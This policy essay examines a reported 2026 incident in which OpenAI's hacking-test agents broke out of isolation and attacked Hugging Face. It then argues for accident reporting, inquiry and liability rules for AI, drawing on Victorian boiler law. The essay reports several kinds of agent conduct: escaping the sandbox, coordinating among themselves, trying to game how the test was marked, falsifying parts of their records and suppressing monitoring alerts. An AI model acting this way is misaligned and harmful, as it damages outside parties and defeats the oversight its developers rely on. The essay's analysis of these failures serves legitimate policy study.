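In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. To measure their full ability, it switched off the safeguards that normally stop them. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which it intended to isolate from one another and from the open internet.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face that began on 11 July.

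Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. It announced on 16 July that an attacker had carried out more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. OpenAI had not yet connected the attack to its own test. It announced the connection on 21 July. It was still unclear then whether the agents had taken data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

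California's reporting law did not apply to the attack. A state official told legislators on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold". Nobody had died or been injured, and according to KQED the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. In 1883, the owner of a boiler that exploded had to report it by the next day even if nobody was hurt. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both the reporting law and the vetoed S.B. 1047, believes that S.B. 1047 would have covered the attack.

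### METR's inquiry

OpenAI invited two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. They worked at its offices for six days in July and August and published their report on 26 August. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and reasoned. Even if all three had been there every day, each would have had to read about 70 very long records a day, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. About 7% of the records they evaluated also contained small passages that the agents had falsified.

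OpenAI first said that its models attacked Hugging Face to look for test answers that might be stored there. METR's inquiry found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was marked. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to appear to have succeeded. Hiding the answers better would not have removed that motive, but checking the tasks beforehand might have.

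OpenAI limited what the investigators could examine. The inquiry covered 26 June to 13 July, although Mission Local reports that OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. The inquiry excluded earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and how well the company had responded. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, though METR reports that, except where it noted otherwise, the company removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

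METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It also acknowledges that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outside investigators affected its drafting and editing decisions. A commissioner under the 1882 Act had no such worry because he did not need an invitation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR now thinks investigators need to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for an inquiry to be thorough. A Victorian boiler court could demand documents and testimony from anyone.

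### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading the public and knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He argues that this makes OpenAI a "public nuisance", a legal term for conduct that harms or endangers the general public. He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices he objects to. In the suit, he calls the hack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

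OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July.

Some of Bonta's evidence comes from those publications, including OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. If publishing such findings leads to lawsuits, other companies have a reason to keep quiet. American law deals with a similar problem in aviation by keeping the official conclusions about an air crash out of lawsuits for damages. That would be a poor rule for AI, because the developer holds nearly all the evidence and victims often have no other way to get it. Compulsory notice is a better answer, because companies that stayed silent would be breaking the law.

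### Notice, inquiry and publication for AI

The 1882 Act required notice of a boiler explosion whether or not anyone was hurt. An AI law could similarly list events that must be reported even if they cause no harm, such as a model accessing a computer without permission or disabling its own monitoring software. Any exemption for tests should cover only events that stay inside the test.

Such a list need not overwhelm officials. Bonta described the attack as one of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), and the Board of Trade dealt with about 70 explosions a year. The true number of AI incidents is probably higher, and officials would have to sort the serious ones from the rest. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing S.B. 53, treats that sorting as one of the state's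 main decisions and argues that the government must receive more information on serious incidents.

Failures to report would be harder to detect, because outsiders might never learn of an incident that stayed inside a developer's computers. S.B. 53 helps by protecting employees who report dangers, but regulators would also need the power to inspect records.

*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen S.B. 53. In September Governor Newsom ordered new safety rules that revive parts of S.B. 1047, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He also signed two laws on AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the state must set up a register of auditors by 2029. These auditors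 will check whether companies comply with state law, but the register could also supply the "competent and independent" investigators that an accident inquiry needs.

Publishing accident reports needs more care with AI than it did with boilers in 1884. A report on a boiler explosion could not help anyone cause another, but a full report on an AI attack might show criminals a flaw that nobody had repaired. Investigators could withhold the technical details until it was fixed. An anonymised yearly summary is not an adequate substitute, because customers could not tell which company had the accident and a victim could not use it in court.

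### Finding a liable party

After a boiler explosion, the remains usually lay on the owner's premises, and nobody doubted whose boiler it was. Hugging Face could see that it was under attack but not whose models were responsible, and OpenAI identified them later. More than one model took part (three, according to a Bloomberg report cited by KQED), but they all belonged to OpenAI, so the number did not matter much for liability. If they had come from several companies, a court would have had to work out what each company had contributed.

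A claimant normally has to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. Suppose a small company adapts an open-weight model for a health app, and the app gives a user fatal advice. The company and the model's original developer can each blame the other's work. Neither may have kept a record of the conversation, and repeating the question may not reproduce the advice, because a model can answer the same question differently each time.

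When the provider has a record of the conversation, the dispute is usually over whether the conversation caused the harm. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, citing Adam Raine's death and a mass shooting at Florida State University. According to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*, the state's claims include negligence, public nuisance and strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. In its complaint, the state also seeks to hold Altman personally liable. OpenAI can argue that many things contribute to a suicide or a shooting.

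The committee of 1871 proposed a sensible answer to part of this problem, which was to make the user of a burst boiler prove that he was not to blame. A new EU directive on defective products does something similar, and member states must apply it from 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI, and claimants need not prove fault. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective or caused the harm if the technology makes proof too difficult. Only individuals can claim, so the directive would not help a company in Hugging Face's position. It also exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a business.

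Public nuisance law offers another way to hold companies liable when nobody can show whose product caused the harm. In 2017 a California appeal court held three companies responsible for lead paint in old houses, although the authorities had not shown whose paint was in which house. The companies settled in 2019 for $305 million. They had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous, so it would be harder to make the same case against a developer that published a general-purpose AI model for honest uses.

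Victorian law mostly held the boiler's user responsible, even though bad design, fittings or repairs caused nearly a third of the explosions that Marten studied. The injured could easily find the mill owner, and he could choose a better boiler-maker next time. Lawmakers could likewise make a business liable for the AI it uses, including open-weight models, and leave it to recover any damages it pays from its supplier. A business that had downloaded a model for free would probably have no supplier to sue, so it would have a reason to test the model carefully or pay for one with a guarantee. The rule would not help the victim of a criminal who ran an open-weight model at home and could not be identified.
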